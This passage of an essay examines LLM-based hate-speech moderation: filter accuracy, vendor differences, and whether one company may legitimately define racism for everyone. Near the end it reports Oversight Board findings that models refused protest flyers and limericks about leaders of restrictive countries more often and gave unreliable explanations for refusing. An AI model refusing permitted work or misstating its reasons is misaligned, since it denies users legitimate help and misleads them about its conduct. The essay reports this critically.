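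The test somewhat disadvantaged the systems. The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the targeted group, but the first prompt didn't mention this and the second did, so part of the improvement may come from that fact rather than the definitions. The annotators also agreed only weakly with each other, which limits how closely any system could match their majority. Weak agreement could easily explain a kappa near zero. It is a less convincing explanation for scores below zero in almost every system, though with 100 posts per slur each score is imprecise.

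### Newer models, and rules that a model wrote

The eight systems in that study date from about 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested newer ones, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu. They gave each model a three-part policy and 500 posts from HateXplain. The policy defined hate speech as content that attacks, demeans or incites hatred against people for a protected characteristic, and distinguished it from normal posts and those that are merely offensive.

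Given only the policy, Flash-Lite matched the annotators' label on 60% of posts. Of the 137 posts that mentioned one of eight groups but that the annotators had not labeled hate speech, Flash-Lite called 56 (41%) hate speech and GLM-5.2 called 75 (55%). Many of these posts were offensive, but the policy required the models to distinguish offensive posts from hate speech, and they often failed to do so.

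Badhe and Tiwari then kept the policy fixed and had a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, study Flash-Lite's mistakes on 480 labelled posts. Argon wrote ten additional rules, which they call a "decision playbook". Flash-Lite had to check the exceptions before the violations, and each rule stated when it did not apply. The playbook raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 69%, correcting 79 verdicts but making 37 correct ones wrong. They also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write a playbook. The table shows how many posts Flash-Lite wrongly called hate speech for the five groups most relevant to race and migration.

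| Group mentioned | Posts that were not hate speech | Policy only | With Gemini's rules | With Claude's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people ("African" in the dataset) | 23 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Muslims | 19 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Jews | 11 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Refugees | 17 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| White people | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| All eight groups | 137 | 56 | 23 | 36 |

The numbers for single groups are too small to rank the groups, but the totals are good evidence that a short policy leaves a lot undecided and that more specific guidance can prevent many wrongful flags. The gains carried over to GLM-5.2, which was not used to write the rules. This result is better than the earlier studies would suggest, and may mean that newer models can use detailed exceptions when given them.

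Someone still has to supply them, though, and these results changed while the wording of the official policy stayed the same. Under one of Gemini's rules, the filter should treat "cultural or socioeconomic stereotyping" and partisan hostility towards migrants as merely offensive, unless the post uses severe racial slurs, calls the group subhuman or incites violence. Under the policy itself, content that demeans people for their race or immigrant status is hate speech. Blum would call some of those stereotypes racist, and Meta bans certain stereotypes outright. A policy team could reasonably adopt the narrower standard, but here it came from the votes of HateXplain's crowd workers, who had often disagreed. The rule wasn't a reliable summary of those votes either. When Flash-Lite cited it in training, the model's verdict matched the label 30 times and missed it 33 times.

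One clear merit of the playbook is that staff can read that rule and delete it, which they could never do with the same tendency in a classifier's weights. But they would have to look for it and care about more than accuracy, which would probably fall if they removed the rule.

On a second collection, where the policy alone had mostly missed implied stereotypes, the learned rules made Flash-Lite stricter. Accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but the number of posts wrongly flagged as hate speech rose from two to five of the 27 relevant posts. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the method, which moves the filter's decisions closer to the labels.

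Platforms can also supply past decisions alongside the rules. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read instructions in ordinary language but return only a choice or a number. In one test, the models had to pick which of 41 categories in Facebook's hate speech policy a sentence violated, if any. Similar past cases generally helped Jev choose the right category. Across the tests, they often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling violations from harmless posts.

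None of this shows what the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Flash-Lite is a small, fast model, and Badhe and Tiwari switched off its reasoning step. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote rules in their study but did not judge the test posts. These two models may well follow a definition much more closely, but a platform that filters billions of posts has a strong financial reason to use a cheaper model.

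### The same sentence in seven systems

Some companies buy a moderation service and never write a definition. They depend entirely on the vendor's standard, and those standards differ a good deal from vendor to vendor. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran the same sentences through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective.

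According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes generated 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase. Some also ended with a call for exclusion or violence. The groups were referred to both by neutral names and by slurs. Because the researchers used every combination, they could trace a change in verdict to a single part of the sentence.

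Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to label a sentence hate speech, while GPT-4o and Perspective applied that label less readily. The systems' results matched more closely for race, gender and sexual orientation than for class, education or personal interests, and they varied widely for Christians. Results for race probably matched more closely because nearly every definition of hate speech names it.

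A small share of the sentences were neutral or positive, including ones that called a group "great people" but used a slur for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated the slur as harmful regardless of the rest of the sentence, while the other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. Both approaches are defensible. Most of the Oversight Board's members took something close to the first approach in the South African case, where they thought the word too hurtful to allow in a political argument. A site owner who installs one of these systems also adopts its approach, perhaps without ever learning that there was a choice.

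The study used artificial sentences, most of them blunter than the posts people argue about, so it can't show how often the systems would disagree on a real website. Even when the systems agree, they may be wrong. But the study does show that "we use AI to remove hate speech" doesn't fully describe a company's policy unless the company also says which AI it uses.

Identical words can also get different verdicts within one system. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added explicit and implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to posts and checked whether LLMs changed their verdict on whether the posts were hateful. Verdicts flipped more often for some ethnicities than for others, and less often with larger models. A flip is not always a mistake. Someone who accepts "prejudice plus power" thinks the speaker's race should matter, as does anyone who would allow only insiders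 to use a reclaimed slur. But a company with a symmetric rule should want no flips for ordinary insults, and it could not tell from its prompt whether it was getting any.

Developers also change their models. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and recorded refusals. Refusals were rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model. But in August 2025 GPT-4.1 began to refuse text about Israel substantially more often, without any announcement from OpenAI. Reproducing encyclopedia text is a different task from judging posts, but filters face a similar risk. As when Jigsaw retrained Perspective, the standard a platform enforces could change even if its prompt stays the same.

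### What the developer has already decided

A prompt can settle much of the matter. Its author can name caste as a protected characteristic, include or exclude attacks on white people, and limit the rule to dehumanising speech. The models in these experiments usually became stricter or more lenient as the definition required, and a company that writes a narrow rule will generally get fewer removals.

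The developer's training has most influence where the prompt's wording leaves room for judgement, as it does for many of the posts people argue about. Training largely determines what the model counts as demeaning, how strict it is before anyone instructs it, and whether it can recognise exceptions such as quotation or reclaimed use. The prompt's author can name these exceptions, but the model may respond by allowing more posts of every kind.

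A platform can test how much its prompt affects the model's verdicts. It could run a few hundred recent posts under its real policy and then under a deliberately opposite one, and look for posts that should get different verdicts but get the same one. On those posts the model is applying its developer's standard. The platform would also need labels from people, including members of the groups concerned, and should count wrongful removals and missed attacks separately, since reducing one can increase the other. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Even a perfect result would show only that the filter applies the definition as written, not whether the person who wrote it had any right to choose it for everyone else.

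## Is it legitimate for one company to fix the standard for everyone?

Even if a filter applies its written definition of racism perfectly, users may still object that the definition is wrong or that the company had no business choosing it for them. A rule is correct if it condemns the posts that deserve it, and accepted if the people under it go along with it willingly. Being correct or accepted does not show that whoever imposed the rule had the right to do so.

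If an elected parliament passes a mistaken law on hate speech, most citizens who think it mistaken will still agree that parliament was entitled to pass it. In the segregated American South, most white residents accepted unjust rules that legislators had no right to impose on Black people whom they kept from voting.

Legitimacy is the right to impose a rule on people who disagree with it. Philosophers have variously based it on consent, democratic votes, fair procedures and good results. Social scientists often study "perceived legitimacy", which is roughly whether people accept an authority and is easier to measure. Companies have a practical interest in perceived legitimacy, because people who accept an authority tend to obey it even when a decision goes against them.

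### What users will accept

Would people accept a decision about a racist post more readily from a panel of experts than from an algorithm? Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 93 American Facebook users in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. Each participant saw four real posts from a set of nine that people tended to disagree about, including some possible hate speech. The researchers invented a decision for each post and attributed it to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it, and their answers were added up to give a score between 5 and 25.

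The researchers had expected juries to do best, but experts scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. The other differences between processes were too small to be sure of. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more than which process made it. Each additional point of agreement raised the score by about 1.9 points, roughly what a company would gain by replacing an algorithm with experts. About half of the participants named the algorithm as the most impartial process, but more participants called it the least trustworthy than called it the most trustworthy.

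People may call a process legitimate because it gave them the answer they wanted. To avoid this problem, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of different decision-makers while supposing that they disagreed with the decision. On a seven-point scale, a small panel of subject experts scored about 4.2, a computer algorithm 3.0, and the head of the social media company 2.8, about the same as a coin flip. Large juries of ordinary people who had passed a test of news knowledge and discussed the post scored about as high as experts. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above small juries with no qualifications.

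These results suggest that a company would struggle to get users to defer to its chief executive's judgement. But Martel's participants judged decisions about misleading posts, not racist ones, and did so in 2023, before most people had heard of LLMs as moderators. Only 3% of Pan's participants were Black, or about three people, so the study can't show what the likely targets of anti-Black abuse would accept. Both studies also measured views on who should judge individual posts, not on who should write the rule. A company could probably raise its scores by hiring a panel of professors to apply a definition of racism that it had written alone.

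### Easy and hard cases

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that researchers have focused too much on the accuracy of LLM moderators and should ask whether the moderators' decisions are legitimate. Where people reasonably disagree, a company can set a single standard of accuracy only by imposing one set of values on the whole platform. Huang found at least one dissent in 26 of the 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the twenty years to June 2024. If the justices often disagree about the limits of speech after months of deliberation, a platform is unlikely to find an answer that all its users regard as accurate.

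Huang's solution is to hold easy and hard cases to different standards. Easy cases have clear answers, so users can expect the platform to decide them accurately and quickly, and to be open about how its system works. In hard cases, the platform should give people good reasons for its decision and a chance to take part, for example through notice, comment and appeal.

A case can be hard because the moderator lacks context. "William is such a Cheesehead" could be an affectionate remark about a fan of an American football team or an old insult to a Dutchman. A case can also be hard because a rule is vague, two rules conflict, or applying a rule literally would defeat its purpose. Facebook faced conflicting rules when it removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. It later restored the picture for its historical importance, despite the ban on child nudity.

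The distinction between easy and hard cases fits what annotators do. In research for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), pairs of reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether a chatbot had refused a request (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96). Members of targeted communities agreed far less when they judged reclaimed slurs for Chance and colleagues. A post that calls Black people vermin is an easy case of racism, while the post about Asians and maths is a hard one. Even in easy cases, Huang wants platforms to check who suffers from the errors. A system that is right 99.99% of the time is still worrying if most of its mistakes fall on racial minorities.

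Huang's proposed workflow gives LLMs a modest role. Older classifiers would handle the clearer categories, such as pirated films. An LLM would look for hard cases in categories like hate speech, pass them to people, and help those people explain their decisions to users. Huang suggests finding hard cases by looking for posts on which the model reports low confidence, but this would probably miss many of them, since models are often confident about posts that divide annotators. Huang also suggests comparing the model's verdict with a human's, which looks more promising.

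The explanations are a bigger worry, because the reasons a model gives may not have influenced its verdict, as Chance and Chang's tests suggested. Huang accepts that a misleading explanation justifies nothing, and thinks users may need a right to contest it.

These are good proposals for treating the losing side decently, but they are less helpful on who may write the definition of racism. Huang wants users to have a say in revising the rules as well as in appeals, but does not settle how far a company would have to follow what they say. Consulting everyone and then doing what it had always planned may make a company more courteous, but it does little to justify the company's authority to set the rules.

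### Reasons that other people could accept

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that free people will always disagree about religion and morality, often without anyone being foolish or wicked. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that a state's use of force on such people is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse. He therefore thought that officials and citizens should use "public reason" on fundamental questions, giving one another reasons that don't depend on a doctrine only some of them hold.

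"Reasonable" here means willing to live with others on fair terms as equals. Someone who wants the law to treat another race as inferior isn't reasonable in this sense, so their objection to a rule against racial abuse doesn't make the rule illegitimate.

If a company had to meet Rawls's standard, it could easily defend a ban on calling people subhuman because of their race, since the ban follows from equal citizenship. It would have more trouble defending a rule based only on the claim that people of colour cannot be racist, because that claim depends on a disputed theory. Supporters of an asymmetric rule could instead argue, with evidence, that abuse does more damage to the equal standing of people who already face discrimination. Supporters of a symmetric rule could answer that equal citizens are owed equal protection. Both arguments seem to qualify as public reasons, so the standard rules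 out some defences of a definition but doesn't settle whether it should be symmetric or asymmetric.

Rawls expected deadlocks like this. He argued that citizens should then vote for what they sincerely think is most reasonable, and that the result binds the losers. A platform's users have no such vote.

It is also doubtful that Rawls's standard applies to a platform. He was writing about the state, and allowed churches, universities and other associations to reason in their own ways within the law. A knitting forum seems to be such an association, but it is harder to say the same of a network with billions of users, where politicians campaign. Rawls died in 2002, before any such network existed, and it is unclear how his theory applies to one.

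Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied a similar approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into their systems. He discussed three ways of finding such principles.

One way to choose a standard for everyone is to look for values that people share despite their other disagreements, with human rights as a likely source. This approach would support a rule against inciting racial hatred, but it would not settle exactly where incitement begins, since governments that signed the same human rights treaties disagree about that.

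Gabriel's second method uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Suppose you might turn out to be a Dalit in a hostile village, a Black teenager whose dialect the filter misreads, or a white comedian. You would probably want firm protection against dehumanising abuse, and you would want the filter to leave harmless dialect alone. Whether you would want insults to every race penalised equally depends on how much harm you think each insult does, which the thought experiment doesn't determine.

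The third method is to combine people's actual views by voting or discussion. It can answer any question, but the answer depends on who takes part, and a majority may vote to leave a minority unprotected. So all three methods could support a rule against the worst racial abuse, but they may well lead to different rules for the milder posts that people argue about.

### The case for a single standard

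A defender of central control could argue as follows.

1. A rule should treat like cases alike, and one standard does this better than thousands of local ones.
2. Minorities need protection from hostile majorities in the places where they live, and local rules may not provide it.
3. A company can publish a single standard, and outsiders can then challenge it.
4. The owner of a private service may set its terms, and people who object can go elsewhere.
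5. Therefore, a company may fix one standard for racism and enforce it on all its users.

Only the fourth premise is about anyone's right to decide. The first three give reasons to think a central standard would be useful, but usefulness alone doesn't give anyone authority. The fourth would also entitle an owner to enforce a silly standard, or to allow racist abuse wherever the law does. A good version of the argument therefore needs the fourth premise to establish the company's right and the first three to explain why it should use that right to set a central standard.

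The first premise is difficult to apply because people disagree about which cases are alike. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, discuss this problem in automated hiring and lending. A tall man and a short woman may be alike for an employer hiring people to make widgets, but not for one hiring players for a men's basketball team. Whether two cases are alike depends on the purpose of the rule. "White people are all liars" and "Black people are all liars" are alike if a filter exists to stop racial insults, but may not be if it exists to protect groups from domination. The company therefore can't use consistency to decide which purpose its filter should have.

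Creel and Hellman argue that treating similar applicants differently doesn't in itself wrong anyone. It usually just means the employer is choosing less efficiently than it could. But they allow that an employer may wrong applicants if it announces its criteria, people rely on them, and it then uses different ones. This helps the defender of a single standard, because platforms announce their rules. A user who has spent years building an audience within those rules has a fair complaint if the company applies them to her and not to others. But her complaint supports enforcing the published rules evenly, whatever they are, and it would be just as strong under a local standard.

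The second premise raises an old dispute about hate speech law. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended such laws in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He imagined a Muslim father walking with his children and coming across signs telling people not to serve Muslims or speak to them. Waldron thought that members of a decent society should be able to go to work, shop and take their children to school without having to wonder whether others will accept them there. He argued that hate speech undermines this assurance and shows other racists that they are not alone. He distinguished this harm from offence, and did not think the law should protect people from hurt feelings.

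C. Edwin Baker, an American law professor, opposed hate speech laws because he thought a state must respect its citizens as autonomous people. He argued that people disclose their values when they speak, and that a state that silences them for this, even when the values are hateful, fails to respect them and weakens its claim to their obedience. He also held that speech does harm mostly by persuading listeners, who are responsible for what they then do, and he doubted that bans prevent racial violence. Waldron replied that a speaker's interest in disclosing his values doesn't cancel the damage to his targets' standing, and that laws can leave him free to express his opinion in more moderate terms.

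Waldron's argument gives a platform good reason to remove posts telling people that a race or caste does not belong among them. A filter may even protect assurance better than a court, because it can act before many people have seen the post. But the argument gives little support to a filter that removes clumsy jokes, and Waldron was defending laws that legislatures had passed. Baker's argument is about the state, which can fine and imprison people, and a company that deletes a post does something much less serious. But Baker also campaigned against letting a few owners dominate the media, so his argument shouldn't be read as support for central control.

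A weakness in the second premise is that a central standard protects local minorities only as long as the company wants to protect them. When Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025, some groups lost protection in many countries at once. A defender can reply that a distant company often still protects a minority better than the neighbours would, especially if the company wants the minority as customers. That seems right in many places, but the protection then depends on the company's business strategy.

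### Consent, exit and hidden rules

Nobody elected Meta or OpenAI to define racism, but the usual answer is that users agreed to the terms when they signed up and can leave if they dislike them. David Hume mocked a similar argument about governments in 1748. He wrote that saying a poor peasant consents to his country's government by staying there is like saying a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, though he would have to jump into the sea to leave.

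Many people use several social networks and can leave one fairly easily, and some large networks have lost their users to rivals. But leaving is hard for a shopkeeper whose customers all find her on Facebook, or for a grandmother whose family shares its photographs there. A small forum with many competitors therefore has a stronger right to set its own terms than a network that people can hardly avoid.

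The argument that users can leave if they object to a company's standard is even weaker when the company supplies filters to other sites, because a user who quits one site may find that the next uses the same model. The owners of both sites accepted the supplier's terms, but the user didn't, and may not know the supplier's name. Wide use of a filter also doesn't show that site owners or researchers endorsed its standard. Hartmann and colleagues attribute Perspective's popularity partly to its being free, to Google's reputation and to the fact that others were already using it. People wanted results they could compare with earlier ones, so wider use gave others more reason to adopt it.

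Users may have more choice in future. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, Dave Willner has suggested that LLMs could run moderation that individuals or communities tailor for themselves. For now, users who must accept one company's standard or leave the platform have consented to it only in a fairly weak sense.

The lack of a vote is a weaker objection to a company setting the standard than it may seem. Newspaper editors choose which letters to print without a vote. A global vote on a rule about caste might also fail to protect Dalits, who would be a tiny minority of voters. Judges in many countries are unelected too, but they apply laws that elected legislators can change, and they must publish their reasons. A company without voters needs some comparable check on its power.

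Meta has gone further than most companies in opening its rules to outside scrutiny. It publishes them, and Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 Board recommendations that the company had responded to by December. A response can be a refusal, but most platforms don't offer even that. Companies that only supply models offer less. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that no company besides Meta has publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

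Even when a platform publishes a general rule, users normally can't see the full prompt, the threshold or how the developer trained the model. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal theorist Lon Fuller argued that a ruler who keeps the rules secret, or changes them so often that nobody can follow them, has failed to make law at all. People can't be at fault for breaking a rule they had no means of knowing. A user who loses her account under a secret definition of racism has much the same complaint, although a platform isn't a legal system.

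Companies reply that if they published everything, racists would use it to evade the filter. This is a good reason to keep some details private, such as a list of disguised spellings, but not to hide the definition. Users need to know whether the rule covers misleading crime statistics or exempts reclaimed slurs, and telling them would help few people evade the filter.

Silent changes, such as Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective, are harder to excuse. Courts also overrule their own decisions, but they say when they have done so and why. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring with a later version of Perspective changed the order of 37 language models in a well-known ranking, though the models hadn't changed. *Watch Your Language* (2023) reports that LLMs' performance in applying communities' rules also shifted as developers updated the models, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

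The digital rights group EFF argued early in the pandemic that platforms' new automated moderation should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. Six years later, it wrote that such moderation had become permanent. People tolerated this power in an emergency, but companies need a better justification for using it routinely.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose that five websites each use a different filter, and each filter wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts in African American English. If the filters make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five will remove a particular harmless post is one in 100,000, so its author can nearly always publish it somewhere. If all five sites use the same filter, the chance is one in ten. The average number of wrongful removals and the accuracy of each site are the same in both cases, but the shared filter makes a writer much more likely to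 be unable to publish a post on any of the sites.

Creel and Hellman think arbitrary algorithms are morally troubling when they exclude the same people from many opportunities. If one employer refuses to interview people with purple shoelaces, they are unlucky but can apply elsewhere. If thousands of employers use one tool with the same quirk, those people are shut out of a whole area of life and are owed a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that serves each employer's interests may not be justified if it excludes people from enough opportunities. Breaking up a monopoly might not solve the problem, because rival companies often train their models on the same data, and the models then make the same mistakes.

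How bad this is depends on what people lose. A deleted comment is a small loss compared with a job, but an activist or journalist who loses her accounts on every major platform is much closer to the situation Creel and Hellman describe.

Perspective's mistakes may also have spread to language models. Of the papers in Hartmann and colleagues' review, 29 used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from training data, and 61 used it to evaluate models. Because Perspective too readily flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs, the filtering would have removed a disproportionate amount of both, leaving fewer harmless examples of them for models to learn from. If researchers then used Perspective to evaluate the models, a model that shared its mistakes could score well because of them.

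Hartmann and colleagues haven't measured the size of this effect, and they acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is mostly qualitative. But it would help explain why changing tools may not change the standard. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so a site that switches to it keeps much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to define toxicity together with the communities it affects and to record where those communities disagree. They think a standard can be legitimate without consensus, as long as nobody averages the disagreement away.

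The best defence of a central standard is that it lets a company correct a mistake everywhere at once, as long as the company looks for mistakes and wants to fix them. Jigsaw found in its early tests that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, disclosed the problem and ran a public competition to reduce it. If a thousand websites had each built their own filter, many would probably have made the same error without ever finding it. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that Perspective attracted so much criticism partly because Jigsaw disclosed so much, and that tools whose makers disclose less may be no better.

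For hiring, Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision, so that nobody faces the same model's quirks every time. This would work badly for filtering abuse, because a racist could repost the same insult until a lenient model let it through. Two users could also post the same joke and get different verdicts. Websites could avoid this drawback and keep most of the benefit by each choosing a different model, provided the models really differed.

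### Money and politics

Companies also have commercial motives. Facebook, for example, changed how it enforced its rule on racial hate after an advertisers' boycott. Such motives don't make the rules wrong. A café owner who throws out a customer for racist abuse has done the right thing even if she acted mainly to protect her income. Politicians act from self-interest too, and fear of losing customers can discipline a company rather as fear of losing votes disciplines a government.

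The comparison is limited because each citizen has one vote, while a large advertiser has far more influence than a user. A small minority that advertisers don't care about may have little say in a definition that greatly affects it. Rawls's test is useful here even if it doesn't strictly apply to companies. A user who loses her account couldn't be expected to accept "our advertisers prefer it" as a reason.

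Governments can influence the standard too. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the policy's premise speculative. If regulators pursued such cases, they might have to decide which statements about racism are factual and which are ideological, and developers would have a strong incentive to guess what the regulators would decide. An elected government arguably has a better claim than a company to make such decisions, but its mandate comes from its own citizens, and a model trained to satisfy US regulators may also be used to judge posts in Lagos and Delhi.

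The Oversight Board's July 2026 research suggests that models may already be applying some countries' political restrictions to users elsewhere. In March, its researchers asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. Five of the places they chose enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The researchers wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, so no restrictive government had authority over the exchange.

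Some models explained a refusal by citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then produced flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles. Asked for a flyer against the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not break the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

The Board couldn't tell whether companies had chosen this behaviour, models had absorbed it from their training data, or something else was responsible. The explanation may be fairly innocent: a protest flyer can put its owner in much more danger in Riyadh than in Santiago, and a model trained to keep users safe might hesitate for that reason. This is less convincing for a limerick requested from Australia. Users had no way to find out which explanation was right, and the Board wants AI companies to disclose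 government requests and tell users when a legal restriction affects an answer.

The study didn't involve racism or filters, and a model that refuses to write a flyer might still judge other people's posts fairly. But a model that has absorbed a state's view of its rulers could also have absorbed that state's view of a minority it persecutes. Researchers could check by giving a model the same insult about many ethnic groups and seeing whether it allows it more often when the target's government treats that group with contempt.

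## Who else could decide, and what happened when it was tried?

A company that doubts its right to define racism for everyone can hand part of the decision to other people. It can choose whose judgement the model imitates, ask the public or the targets of racist posts what the rule should be, or let users pick their own filters. It can also keep the decision and let outsiders review how it decides. All of these have been tried, but mostly in small studies or on chatbots, so there is little evidence from large filters.

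### Choosing a jury

When engineers train a classifier on majority votes, the standard depends on who happened to sign up as an annotator. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Jury Learning* that the filter's operator should choose those people deliberately. Their software learns how each annotator tends to label posts, and the operator specifies the race, gender, politics or other characteristics of a twelve-person jury. For each new post, the software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the post without showing it to them, and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw 100 times and uses the median result, so that one unusual jury can't decide the outcome.

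The training data came from 17,280 people, who had rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The researchers treated an average of 1 or more as toxic. Suppose a platform removes posts at that level, and someone writes, "Asians are just naturally brilliant at maths." The software predicts that Asian jurors would give the post 1.7 on average and that everyone else would give it 0.7. (These ratings are invented.)

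| Asian jurors | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.78 | Keep |
| 3 | 9 | 0.95 | Keep |
| 4 | 8 | 1.03 | Remove |
| 12 | 0 | 1.70 | Remove |

A jury that mirrored the American population would have about one Asian member and would keep the post. An operator who thinks people should have more say over posts about themselves might include four, and the filter would remove the post. Choosing between these juries is a value judgement that better predictions wouldn't help the operator make, because the predictions are the same for both.

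The software can at least show the operator how much a verdict depends on the jury's makeup, by finding the smallest change to the jury that would reverse it. In this case, that change is one seat. A user who learned this would know that the decision was close and would have something specific to object to in an appeal.

Jury learning predicted individual annotators' ratings better than an ordinary classifier did. Its average error was 0.61 points, compared with the classifier's 0.90, and for Black annotators it was 0.65, compared with 1.12. With only an annotator's group memberships as input, the average error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. This fits Sap's finding that annotators' beliefs predicted their labels better than their race did, and it means that an operator who asks for four Asian jurors still doesn't know much about what they will think.

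Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 volunteer moderators, mostly from the chat service Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the training data, where 74% of the annotators were white. These juries reached a different verdict from an ordinary classifier on about 14% of comments, usually ones that annotators had disagreed about. Some of those differences may be due to the better predictions rather than the choice of jurors. The moderators were also mostly white, and none identified only as Black, so the experiment doesn't show whom Black users would have chosen.

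An operator can abuse this power. The researchers acknowledge that an operator who seats racists on the jury will get a racist filter. A platform could also blame the jury for an unpopular decision, even though the platform picked the jurors and their votes were only predictions. The researchers want operators to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it, as lawyers in American courts can challenge the exclusion of jurors. That would help, but the method also requires a company to keep records of its annotators' race, politics and perhaps sexuality, and those records could leak.

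### Asking the public

A company can also ask the public directly what the rules should be. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers, so it could train one model on its own list and another on the public's, and compare them.

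Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful suggestions, leaving 275 statements. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.45. The organisers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, so a statement was dropped if fewer than about 72% of either group agreed with it. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

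Participants agreed that an AI should not say or encourage racist things, and this is one of the 75 final principles. They agreed on little about what racism is. The organisers wrote some statements to start the voting, including that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should actively correct historical injustices. Neither is among the final principles. A proposal not to train AI on "the principles of DEI" also failed. Anthropic's own list told the model to avoid stereotypes and microaggressions, which the public's list does not mention. If anything, the public's principles about impartiality and treating everyone equally well lean towards a symmetric rule.

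This is roughly what to expect from a method that looks for statements almost nobody dislikes. People can all vote against racism and still disagree about whether the maths post is racist, which is what a filter has to decide. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing such constitutions, cites earlier research in which specific principles gave better control over the finer details of a model's behaviour than general ones. So the principles that are easiest to agree on may be the least useful to a filter.

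The model trained on the public's principles performed about as well as the other model on tests of language and mathematics, and it relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test of social bias. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether a model obeyed its principles, and *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet tested this for individual principles. In March 2024, Anthropic drew on the exercise to add a principle on respect for people with disabilities to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models.

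*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority", which is a little unfair because either opinion group could block a statement. But the software formed those groups from people's votes, and a racial minority might be spread across both. Suppose 13% of each group is Black, every Black voter rejects a statement, and everyone else accepts it. The statement scores 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76, and passes. The organisers also couldn't balance their sample by race because they depended on a survey company's categories.

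Unlike the voters in that exercise, participants in Meta's Community Forums discussed the issues with each other. Meta organised the forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which surveys a cross-section of the public before and after giving them briefing papers, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts. In December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Majorities in each country accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, provided it told people.

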